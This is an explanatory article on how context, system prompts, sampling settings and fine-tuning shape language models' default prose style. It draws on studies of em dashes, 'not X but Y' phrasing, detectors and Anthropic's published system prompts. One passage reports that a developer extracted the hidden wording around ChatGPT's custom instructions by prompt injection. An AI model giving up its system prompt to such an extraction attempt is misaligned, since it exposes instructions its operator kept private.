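# How prompts, system instructions, skill files and fine-tuning control the prose style of language models

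## Where a model's default style comes from and where it can be changed

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and each has a default style, which is the recognisable way it writes when nobody has told it how to write. Many readers now know this style as even-tempered, tidy and a little too polished, with frequent use of certain words and sentence patterns.

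A user can change a model's default style by putting an instruction into a single request, saving preferences that apply to every conversation, pasting in samples of the prose they want, or loading a ready-made file of writing rules. A company that runs a model can put its own instructions ahead of every conversation. Anyone with the right access can train the model further on texts of their choosing. All these methods act on the same step, the model's choice of the next word or piece of a word.

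### How a model writes a sentence

A model works in tokens, each a word or part of a word. As Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, explains for engineers, the model spends its training predicting the next token of texts from a huge collection. The training procedure keeps adjusting the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its predictions, so as to reduce the error. After training the weights stay put. To write, the model takes in its context, meaning all the text in front of it at that moment, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

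P(next token | context, weights)

The software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the context, and the model computes again.

Take the opening "The library reopened on". A model might give "Monday" a probability of 0.2, "Saturday" 0.15 and "schedule" 0.01, and spread the rest thinly over thousands of other tokens. TWiT's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), an article from a podcast network, compares the draw to rolling weighted dice. A setting called temperature changes how heavily the dice are weighted. If z_i is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, then

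p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A token that is four times as likely as another at temperature T = 1 is sixteen times as likely at T = 0.5 and twice as likely at T = 2, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

In this view, a stylistic habit is a bias in the model's token probabilities. If a model gives slightly too much probability to a dash at the end of each clause, a long reply will contain many dashes. Stylistic choices also reinforce each other because each token becomes context for the next, so one bold heading makes a second more likely.

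When a model strongly favours certain phrasings, its replies in separate chats resemble each other. Mikah Sargent, who presents the programme behind the TWiT article, asked GPT-6 in five fresh chats for a short text cancelling dinner with a friend. Three replies contained the words "I need to cancel dinner tonight", and the other two were identical to each other. According to the article, five chats aren't enough to establish the cause. Still, one would expect this repetition if the model gives most of the probability to a few phrasings.

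### Two places to intervene, and a smaller third

The probability of each next token depends on the context and the model's weights, so changing the model's style requires changing the context, the weights, or how the token is sampled.

Most methods change the context and leave the model's weights unchanged. The context includes the user's request and any writing samples. It also includes custom instructions, which a user saves once and the chatbot adds to each new conversation, and the system prompt, which the company or developer running the model puts before the conversation and which applies to every reply. A skill file is a reusable file of instructions that is added to the context when a task requires it. The model processes all of this text as one sequence of tokens, and each part stops affecting the style once it is removed.

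Context can still change a model's output substantially without further training. Türkoğlu cites the early model GPT-3, whose accuracy on a trivia test rose from 64.3% to 71.2% when its prompt included worked examples. Context can also change style. When Sargent gave GPT-6 the missing details and two invented messages in clipped shorthand, it produced "Work ran late. Can't do dinner tonight. Sorry. Thursday instead." GPT-3's developers left open whether examples in a prompt teach a model something or only help it recognise a task from its training. Similarly, samples of prose may only select a style that the weights already support.

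Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on chosen texts, changes the model's weights, so the new style needs no instructions and takes up no room in the context. It is also harder to undo than an instruction, and somebody has to collect the texts, pay for the computing and have access to the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but whether a commercial model can be fine-tuned depends on what the company offers.

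The smaller option is to change how the software draws tokens. Someone running an open-weight model can raise the temperature, exclude unlikely tokens or forbid particular words. Users of commercial models have less control. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, as well as top-p and top-k, the two common settings for excluding unlikely tokens. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in its guide that Claude Fable 5 keeps Claude Opus 5's restrictions on sampling settings. Users who want to change the style of those models have to change the context or the weights.

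### What "style" covers

Here is an invented notice in something like the default style of a chatbot:

> Millbrook's library has reopened as a gathering place, with longer hours, brighter rooms and a children's corner. It reflects local effort and the town's commitment to learning.

Some of this is vocabulary ("testament", "underscoring", "dedicated"), and the dash is punctuation. The sentence patterns include a denial followed by a correction, a list of three, and an "-ing" clause added to a statement that was already complete. The bold title over three sentences is formatting. The larger structural choices are easier to miss. The notice starts with the significance of the event, ends with a general moral, and omits the day and the opening hours. A local newspaper reporter might have written: "Millbrook library reopened on Monday. It now stays open until nine, and the children's books have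 a room of their own."

Researchers can count some of these features. A team at Carnegie Mellon University gave models extracts from several genres and found that the models used present participle clauses, the "-ing" kind, at two to five times the human rate. The differences from human writing were largest in models with extra training to follow instructions. A text search can find every "underscoring" in a document, but it can't identify a library notice that ends with a moral, so features like that are harder to count.

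### How people and software recognise machine text

The oldest approach is to check a text against a list of signs of AI writing. The University of Calgary (2025), for example, lists "Stands as a…" and "It's important to…", but acknowledges that many people use these phrases without AI. Anyone can inspect and dispute such a list, but it goes out of date as models change.

Software can instead measure how predictable a text is. A scoring model reads the text and records the probability it would have given to each token that actually comes next. The usual summary is perplexity:

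perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(token_i | the tokens before it) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Machine text tends to score low because language models mostly pick likely tokens. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much the predictability varies through a text.

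The remaining approach is to train a neural network classifier on a large number of texts known to be human- or machine-written. Epoch AI puts Pangram and Originality.ai in this group. A classifier may pick up regularities that nobody has named, which also makes it hard to say what it has picked up. Detectors make errors, but one that works well on chatbot prose can help show where the style of that prose comes from.

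### The same opening, continued three ways

A chatbot's weights are set by two rounds of training. Pre-training, the long round of next-token prediction, produces a base model, which only continues text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers and ratings or rewards. Post-training can take much less computing than pre-training. For InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI built from GPT-3, it took under 2% as much, according to Türkoğlu's figures. Post-training might still account for most of a chatbot's default style.

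Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* by comparing assistants with their base models. They took 100 human-written openings, each 75 to 100 tokens long, from each of five genres: scientific abstracts, short fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. Each opening had three continuations, written by the human author, a base model and the assistant trained from that base model. They kept only machine continuations within 20% of the length of the human one, and used the same temperature throughout.

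Their first measure was overlap with existing human writing. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appears verbatim in a collection of about 600 billion tokens of text from before 2023. The average length of those runs is the overlap density. They also recorded the share of words that fell inside matching runs of ten words or more.

| Genre | Density: human | Density: base | Density: assistant | Share in long runs: human | Share: base | Share: assistant |
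|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 | 65% | 38% | 24% |
| Short fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 | 68% | 26% | 12% |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 | 19% | 8% | 5% |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 | 52% | 13% | 8% |
| News | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 | 55% | 25% | 12% |

The human column deserves little weight because the reference collection includes some of the sources that the human passages came from, which almost guarantees high scores. Comparing the assistant with the base model is more informative. The assistant scores lower in every row, though only slightly for opinion pieces. By this measure, post-training moves a model's phrasing away from phrasing that people had already used.

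The detectors gave a much starker result. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistant continuations and 9.2% of the base-model ones. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Both kinds of text are machine-made, so a detector that responded to machine origin itself would have flagged both. The features these two detectors respond to therefore come mostly from post-training. Their makers presumably train them on chatbot output because that is what customers want to catch, which would be consistent with this result. Anand and colleagues had removed garbled base-model text beforehand, so it doesn't explain the low rates. Nearly all the other detectors showed a gap in the same direction. The exception, Fast-DetectGPT, also had a higher rate of false alarms on human text.

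The two kinds of model did not get the same prompt, which is one weakness in the design. Base models received the raw opening, while assistants received a chat message that described the task and told them to begin with roughly the first 50 tokens of the opening. When the team gave both kinds the same raw text, in three pairs of models, the assistants' detection rate was still higher by 50.7 percentage points for Llama, 30.8 for Qwen and 89.9 for Gemma. The form of the prompt may therefore explain a good part of the original gap for Qwen.

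With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, assistant text beat base-model text about 94% of the time on fluency and 97% on relevance to the task. Post-training made the prose both more usable and more recognisable. In many of the models, the researchers could trace part of this shift to a single direction in the internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it makes predictions.

These findings concern English text from open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current commercial standards. Detector scores are also an indirect measure of style. A text can evade Pangram and still be stale, and Anand and colleagues treat the scores only as a sign that two kinds of writing are separable.

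### What post-training does to the prose

Work that uses no detectors supports the same conclusion, with a complication about base models. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off published short stories partway and had four successive versions of OLMo, a 32-billion-parameter model, finish them. The first was the base model. The others came after training on example answers, then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then with rewards for checkable answers. The researchers measured how much style varied from story to story, on a scale where human-written *New Yorker* fiction scores 1. The base model scored 6.03, well above the human figure, and the later versions scored 0.84, 0.49 and 0.52, all below it.

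The base model was far more erratic than the human authors, and the finished assistant was only about half as varied as they were. Emotional tone followed a similar pattern. Sentences expressing conflict made up about 20% of the human continuations, 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the finished assistant's. Human writers in *The New Yorker* and on an open self-publishing site differ sharply in style, yet the assistant's continuations of their stories were almost indistinguishable on the same measure. Li and colleagues say they located the change but did not find its cause, and they did not test whether readers notice it.

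The training stage that narrows a model's output most can differ between models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tracked how many continuations stay plausible at each step in two sizes of an earlier OLMo model. It reports that training on example answers cut that number most in the 7-billion-parameter model (by 42.3%, against 20.5% for preference training), while preference training cut it more in the 13-billion-parameter model (by 25.6%, against 14.9%).

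Training on human preferences may explain why models overuse particular words. Human raters pick the better of two answers, as the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes, and training then pushes the model towards their choices. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and assistant versions of a small Llama model continue thousands of medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the assistant's. They then showed people pairs of abstracts matched for length and content, in which one abstract used more of the words the assistant favoured. Raters chose that abstract 52.4% of the time.

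The preference is very slight. Juzek and Ward suggest that training accumulates it over a great many comparisons until it becomes a habit. The experiment supports the existence of the preference, but the accumulation is still an inference. One result also fits this explanation poorly, because raters chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase.

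Post-training can also remove habits. In a small test in *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in about 8,000 words, and the assistant version used none in about 9,000. Linguistic comparisons across many genres also give mixed results. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the model closest to human writing overall was a base model. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), summarising the same line of work, reports that base models were generally closer to human writing but that there is no single "AI language". Each model differs from human writing in its own way, and the differences vary by genre.

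It is uncertain how far any of this applies to the big commercial models. *Not X, but When* (2026) measured how often models use a Mandarin counterpart of "not X but Y". Commercial models used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.942 in human text, while ten of the twelve small open models in the comparison stayed below 0.5. Results from those ten models alone would have suggested that language models rarely use the construction.

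OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains the origin of a particular habit in a commercial model, which companies rarely do. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it had used in training an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins received higher rewards than answers to the same problem that did not. Nerdy replies made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy system prompt, yet mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate in replies without that prompt. It attributes this spread to the model's shared weights, and says that later training on the model's own outputs may have strengthened the habit.

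OpenAI withdrew the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, which changes the weights of future models. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so for that model the company changed the context instead, adding a line to the system prompt of Codex, its coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the line: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", and so on, unless the user's question calls for them. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the line, for users who want the model to keep mentioning the creatures.

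## Asking a model to drop a habit: the em dash and "not X but Y"

OpenAI's line about goblins is a negative instruction, which names something the model should leave out. ChatGPT users had long written similar instructions about the em dash (—), because many readers took it as a sign of machine writing. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*, ChatGPT used to keep using em dashes despite these requests.

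Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that if users tell ChatGPT in their custom instructions not to use em dashes, "it finally does what it's supposed to do!" Storyboard18 reported the post on 14 November in *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users* (2025).

### What changed and what stayed the same

The announcement came within days of the release of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI promoted as better at following instructions. heise's *Sam Altman* quotes OpenAI's confirmation that ChatGPT had become better at avoiding em dashes "provided you explicitly instruct it to do so in custom instructions". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* pointed out that OpenAI had not made ChatGPT use fewer dashes by default. Some users who gave the instruction still got dashes and posted them in reply to Altman. When OpenAI had ChatGPT write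 an apology for "ruining the em dash", the apology also contained one.

Custom instructions reach the model as text. When OpenAI launched the feature in 2023, it put its own wording around them in the system prompt. Willison described how a developer known as swyx extracted that wording in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*. OpenAI told the model that the user's profile appeared in every conversation and was therefore irrelevant to 99% of requests. That passage introduced facts about the user, so it may not have affected style preferences, but a company can evidently strengthen or weaken a user's saved instructions by rewording the text around them.

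A company can also train the model to respond more strongly to saved instructions. OpenAI uses customers' data partly to teach the model to adapt to them "without overdoing it", according to its help page *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. Altman's post gives no method, though Gizmodo guesses that OpenAI found a way to give custom instructions more weight. The help page also gives a limit of 1,500 characters for the instructions on free accounts and 5,000 on most paid ones. Developers using OpenAI's API have to write a system message instead.

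In terms of next-token probabilities, OpenAI had made the dash less likely only in contexts that contained the request.

### The default changed later

*The Last Fingerprint* gives em dash rates for OpenAI models from before and after the announcement. The models were asked for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, with no system prompt. GPT-4.1, which predates the announcement, used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, and the later GPT-5.4 used 1.43. GPT-5.4's default rate was therefore below the average of 3.23 in eight published essays by human writers, though individual essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12.

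Some later models use even fewer em dashes by default. In a study for the marketing agency Graphite, Druck's *AI Tells* (2026) compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with articles by nine models on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers, while Claude Opus 5 used them at about the human rate. An October update, Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026), added Claude Opus 5.5, which uses them 99% less often than Opus 5. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, gives the underlying rates as 2.92 per 1,000 words for Opus 5 and 0.015 for Opus 5.5, or about one dash in 67,000 words. Graphite gave every model the same prompt and did not ask it to avoid known habits, so these rates are defaults.

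Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, counted 15.2 dashes per 1,000 words in Opus 5's chat replies and 0.8 in Opus 5.5's, according to IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026). Semicolons also fell from 6.10 to 1.64, and the average sentence shortened from 12.1 words to 10.0. Opus 5.5 probably ends the sentence in many places where Opus 5 would have used a dash.

Druck told Franzen that developers have probably targeted the best-known habits, though Graphite's data can't confirm this. Less well-known habits remain, so users who dislike them still have to ask the model to drop them. Astra uses corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as the human writers did. Graphite found 2,548 words, phrases and patterns that Opus 5.5 uses at least twice as often as the human writers did, only 4% fewer than it found for Opus 5.

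### Why "do not use X" is hard to follow

Drucker (2026), in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?*, describes the em dash as a common connector that models use in place of commas and semicolons, so it can appear at almost any clause boundary.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a model writes a text of 800 tokens and gives the em dash a probability of 0.012 at each one. The expected number of dashes is

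800 × 0.012 = 9.6

Now suppose an instruction lowers the log-odds of the dash, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 3 at every token. This divides the odds by e³, or about 20, so p falls to about 0.0006 and the expected number of dashes to about 0.5. The chance that a text still contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0006)^800 ≈ 0.38

The instruction has removed 95% of the dashes, yet 38% of texts still contain at least one. A user who asked for no dashes and checks for any will conclude that the model ignored the request in more than a third of its replies. To get the share of texts with a dash below 1%, the instruction would have to lower the log-odds by about 6.9, dividing the odds by roughly a thousand.

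The calculation treats tokens as independent. In real text, one dash makes another more likely, so dashes would cluster, and more texts would have none at the same average rate.

In *The Last Fingerprint*'s tests, GPT-4.1 used em dashes at a higher rate in longer texts after being told "Do not use em dashes". It used 3.86 per 1,000 words in the shorter essays and 6.97 when asked for 5,000 words, though the longer test covered only three topics.

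The strength of the habit also matters. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for one-word answers to 2,500 prompts and forbade the expected word. A typical prompt asked for the capital of France and ruled out "Paris". Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give the word if nobody had forbidden it, and then sampled 16 answers to each prompt under the ban. The chance of a violation followed

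p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. The formula predicts averages well but individual prompts poorly.

Banning a word also puts it into the model's context. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that models became more likely to mention something after being told not to, especially when distracting text on a related subject followed the instruction. That experiment used synthetic English sentences and measured probabilities without having the models write anything. Rana's results suggest that this rebound is real but explains a minority of failures. The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of the prompts where it failed and in 13% of those where it worked.

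In most of the failures Rana studied, the ban suppressed the word only weakly. Among prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, the ban cut the word's probability by 0.90 on average when it succeeded and by 0.19 when it failed. Successes and failures diverged only in the last six of the model's 28 layers. When Rana replaced the activations in the late layers with those from a run without the ban, the ban's effect shrank, which is good evidence that those layers carry the effect.

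A model told not to answer "Paris" has one chance to break the rule, usually with a highly probable word, whereas an em dash is improbable at nearly every token but has hundreds of chances to appear. Rana's percentages therefore can't serve as failure rates for punctuation, although instructions may well suppress punctuation weakly too.

A model told to avoid em dashes may also join clauses with a spaced hyphen or an en dash instead. An instruction that names only the em dash arguably permits both. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found something comparable inside models that answered questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Some components suppressed "Madrid" while also promoting a favoured alternative from the same category, such as "Paris". Recent models still gave the answer to the question without "not" in 37–71% of cases.

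Counts of em dashes can miss this kind of substitution. *The Last Fingerprint* counted only em dashes, and checked for double hyphens and en dashes only in the output of Meta's Llama models. Any other model could therefore score zero even if its text were full of spaced hyphens. Substitution may not help the user much either. Keleher, in *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from*, switched to en dashes to avoid looking like a machine but decided this was useless, because anyone who notices the difference will judge the content and style anyway.

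### How often models break a ban

Negative instructions often work. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models played Taboo, a game in which the player describes a word without using certain related words. Without a list of words to avoid, only 24.7% to 34.0% of the models' descriptions passed. When the models were given the list, 72.2% passed with reasoning (the working that some models write out before they answer) switched off, and more passed with it on. A model that reasons first can check a draft against the rule, which is harder to do while writing the answer directly.

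Failure figures depend on what counts as a violation. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a task in which models had to write without a particular letter. In 46 of its 146 failures, Claude 4.7 Opus used the letter while restating the rule. In 50 of its 58 failures, GPT-5.5 declared the task infeasible and used the letter in its explanation.

The closest parallel to the em dash comes from Lita, a companion chatbot that runs on an open-weight model. Its developers banned poetic language, including a list of specific words, in the prompt for conversation but not in the prompt for the chatbot's writing about itself, which created an accidental comparison. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) reports that the listed words were 9 to 15 times rarer, per character, where the ban applied. Lita still used unlisted sensory words at 2.1 to 2.2 times the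 rate of the people chatting with it. The developers also banned the ellipsis by name, but this mark, which like the dash fits almost anywhere, still appeared in 13.0% of replies.

### Epanorthosis: denying one description to assert a grander one

The em dash is a single character, so a user can specify exactly what to ban. The "not X but Y" pattern is harder to ban. The sentence pair "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation" contains no word that a user could sensibly forbid, since few people can write for long without "not".

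Rhetoricians call the "not X but Y" figure epanorthosis. The speaker revises what they have just said to strengthen it, soften it or change its substance. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2025) identified the strengthening kind as a habit of language models. Boggia's July 2026 preprint, *Artificial Epanorthosis*, measured how often it occurs and tested ways to reduce it.

Boggia's human texts came from seven genres: Wikipedia articles, news reports, research abstracts, Conan Doyle's fiction, Stack Exchange forum answers from before 2022, Mill's *On Liberty*, and speeches by Lincoln, Jefferson and others. Three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) wrote short texts in the same genres, plus promotional copy, from prompts that mentioned no rhetorical figure. Boggia split all the texts into windows of a few hundred words, and a program counted "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence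 form "Not X. Y". The Epanorthosis Index is the models' rate divided by the human rate for the genre, so 1 means the two rates are equal.

| Genre | Human, per 10,000 words | Claude, per 10,000 words | Index | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstract | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Narrative fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
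| Informal Q&A | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essay | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Promotional | no baseline | 26.4 | – | – |

The models used "not X but Y" more often than people did in speeches and less often in informal answers. Sonnet and Opus accounted for all of the excess in speeches, at 37 and 46 uses per 10,000 words, while Haiku stayed at the human rate with 15. The other differences could easily be due to chance.

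Even the two notable results are weak. Boggia ran seven tests, and neither result would be significant after a strict correction for that. The samples are also tiny. If the windows averaged 300 words, Claude's informal answers totaled about 6,300 words and contained perhaps one instance. The human speeches are at least a century old, so part of the difference may reflect changes in oratory.

The counting program may be a bigger problem. Boggia never checked the English version against human judgement, but two annotators checked an Italian one on 206 windows. They found that 82% of the passages it flagged in model text were genuine, compared with only 17% in human text, because people mostly use "not" and "but" for ordinary contrast. If the English program erred in the same proportions, the human rates in the table would be far too high. A rough calculation on that assumption puts Claude's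 use at about eleven times the human rate in oratory and close to the human rate in informal answers. All these figures are uncertain, since the annotators agreed only moderately on what counted.

Boggia then tested several ways to make "not X but Y" corrections less frequent, all in Italian. Boggia aimed for the human rate for the genre. Removing every correction would go too far, because those that carry information are good writing.

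| Method | Texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction | Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction | Argument | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| One-line instruction | Promotional | 32.3 | 16.8 |
| Best of six drafts | All three genres | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Second pass to rewrite the draft | All three genres | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Adapter trained on preference pairs | Held-out test | 60.3 | 68.9 |
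| Adapter trained on plain examples | All three genres | 75.4 | 1.7 |

All rates are per 10,000 words, and the starting points differ because the tests used different prompts and, in some cases, different models.

The one-line instruction told the Claude models to write affirmatively and avoid phrasing that denies one thing and then asserts a stronger one, and it listed the Italian patterns. The reductions were statistically significant in oratory and argument but not in promotional text. Boggia interprets the averages as a return to the human rate, which is about 14 for Italian oratory and 12 for argument. But Sonnet and Opus dropped to zero while Haiku only about halved its use, so probably none of the three models was near the human rate.

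The next two methods need no training. Software can generate six drafts and keep the one with the fewest instances of "not X but Y", or have the model rewrite its draft in affirmative form. Generating six drafts takes more computing, but Boggia considers it the gentlest method because it keeps phrasing the model produced without being forced. Rewriting removed every instance of the construction, including legitimate ones.

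For the remaining tests Boggia trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that leaves the model's own weights frozen. Where the model would use a weight matrix W, it uses

W + α · BA

in which B and A are small trained matrices and α sets the adapter's strength. The first adapter learned from 570 pairs of emphatic and plain versions of the same content. It learned to rank the plain version higher, yet the model's own writing contained slightly more of the figure than before. The second learned to imitate 797 plain versions directly, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and removed 98% of it. Hobbyists who train stock phrases out of open-weight models do something similar.

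Lowering α can bring some of the figure back. In a further run, the rate was 61.4 with the adapter off, 23.4 at half strength and 4.7 at full strength. At α = 0.75, the rate for argumentative texts was 12.3, almost exactly the human rate. The rate for oratory was already zero at α = 0.5, so each genre needs its own setting. The rate for promotional text rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at α = 0.25 before it fell, but this may be noise, since there were only two prompts per genre.

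Boggia read the adapter's outputs and found them coherent, but did not measure whether they kept their content. The most obvious danger is that a model trained this way also drops corrections the reader needs, and this remains untested.

### Forbidding a habit or describing a style

A user can also describe the prose they want without naming the unwanted habit. *The Last Fingerprint* comes closest to comparing the two approaches. It first asked twelve models for "flowing prose paragraphs only", without headings, bullet points, bold text or other Markdown (the plain-text codes that produce such formatting). The request didn't mention dashes, but Claude Opus 4.6 went from 9.09 em dashes per 1,000 words to 0.19, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.53 to none. GPT-4.1 only went from 10.62 to 9.10.

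In a second experiment with four of the models, the author compared a formatting ban alone with the same ban plus "Do not use em dashes".

| Em dashes per 1,000 words | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 8.46 | 0.75 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| Formatting ban | 0.19 | 0.15 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
| Formatting ban and em dash ban | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

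Claude hardly needed an explicit instruction to avoid em dashes. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, that instruction removed more dashes than the formatting ban did, but not all of them. *The Last Fingerprint* attributes the habit to Markdown in the training data. It argues that models learn to mark boundaries with dashes, and that the em dash survives a formatting ban because it is also legitimate punctuation. Claude's near-zero score fits that explanation less well than GPT-4.1's does, and the author concedes that the theory is hard to test because differences in fine-tuning can explain either outcome.

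Evidence from programming tentatively favours positive instructions. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed more than 99% of instructions that matched their usual way of coding, but compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for instructions that went against it. Models also appeared to follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y". The paper suggests replacing a ban with explicit steps towards the alternative, but does not test this.

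None of these experiments compares a ban alone with a description alone for the same habit. The request for flowing prose included a list of forbidden formatting, and Boggia's one-line instruction described the style to use and named the patterns to avoid. The results suggest using the two together. A description can reduce habits that the user did not think to list, as it did with Claude's dashes, while a ban can help with a model that the description barely affects. When even one dash is unacceptable, it is safer to search the finished text, as Rana recommends for words that a model strongly tends to use.

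## Anthropic's published system prompts for Claude

A company can use the system prompt to give its chatbot writing instructions that apply in every conversation. Anthropic publishes some of the system prompts for Claude's website and apps, the earliest dated July 2024. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) calls Anthropic the only major AI lab to do this for its chat products.

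The recent prompts are thousands of words long and mostly cover safety, Anthropic's products and how to handle sensitive subjects. The style rules fill a few paragraphs. Anthropic usually writes a rule as a description of Claude, as in "Claude never curses unless the person asks".

### "Certainly!" and other stock openers

In its July 2024 system prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5, Anthropic told the model to reply without "unnecessary affirmations or filler phrases" such as "Certainly!", "Of course!" and "Absolutely!". It repeated the ban on "Certainly" in a separate sentence, and also told the model not to open with "I'm sorry" or "I apologize".

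Anthropic's *System Prompts*, an archive of the prompts up to April 2026, lists these rules again in the prompt of 9 September 2024. The prompt of 22 October, when Anthropic released a new version of Sonnet 3.5, dropped them. It instead banned ten phrases of another kind, including "I aim to be direct and honest" and "I need to be clear", and told Claude never to comment on its own honesty.

The new version may have stopped saying "Certainly!" and started announcing how direct it was. Or the "Certainly!" habit may have persisted, and Anthropic replaced a narrow ban with a broad one. The October prompt told Claude to avoid "rote words or phrases" in general, which would cover "Certainly!".

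In its May 2025 prompts for Claude 4, Anthropic included another rule about openers, telling the model not to start a reply by calling the user's question good, great or fascinating. By October, Anthropic had published prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 without that rule.

### Lists, emojis and the word "genuinely"

By October 2024, Anthropic was telling Claude Haiku 3.5 to write in prose unless the user explicitly asked for a list. A year later, the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 also ruled out "excessive bolded text" in reports and explanations, and allowed emojis only if the user asked for them or had just used one.

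The table shows how the rules on lists, emojis and certain words changed during 2026.

| Date | Model | Words to avoid | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Sonnet 4.6 | genuinely, honestly, straightforward | only if requested or essential | only if the user asks or uses one |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | none | only if requested or essential | only if the user asks or uses one |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | genuinely, honestly, actually | only if requested or essential | only if the user asks or uses one |
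| 9 June | Fable 5 | none | only if requested or essential | no rule |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | genuinely, honestly, straightforward | if they help clarity | no rule |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | genuinely, honestly, straightforward | if they help clarity | no rule |
| 9 November | Opus 5 | the same three, plus stock phrases | if they help clarity | no rule |
| 9 November | Opus 4.7 | none | only if requested or essential | only if the user asks or uses one |

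Anthropic now gives each model its own page and translates the page titles, but leaves the prompts in English. The ban on "genuinely" and "honestly" was missing from Opus 4.7's prompt in April but returned six weeks later in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), with "actually" replacing "straightforward" in the list of banned words. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the June prompt for the first model in the Claude 5 family, omits the ban again.

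In July, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) restored the rule against the original three words and added the reason that Claude is honest by default, so it can make its point without words that "come off as disingenuous". Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) repeated both the rule and the reason in September. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared that prompt with Fable 5's and interpreted the rule as a response to a common complaint about Claude's style.

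Giving a reason for the rule might help the model apply it to words that Anthropic didn't list, such as "frankly". A plain list of banned words did not have this effect on the chatbot Lita. Anthropic has not reported whether adding a reason makes a difference.

Anthropic relaxed the list rule in July too. Up to Fable 5, Claude had to write reports and explanations without bullet points unless the user asked for a list. From Opus 5 on, Claude could use lists whenever they made complicated material clearer. The Fable 5.1 prompt rules out formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats, on the grounds that it makes the conversation feel more formal.

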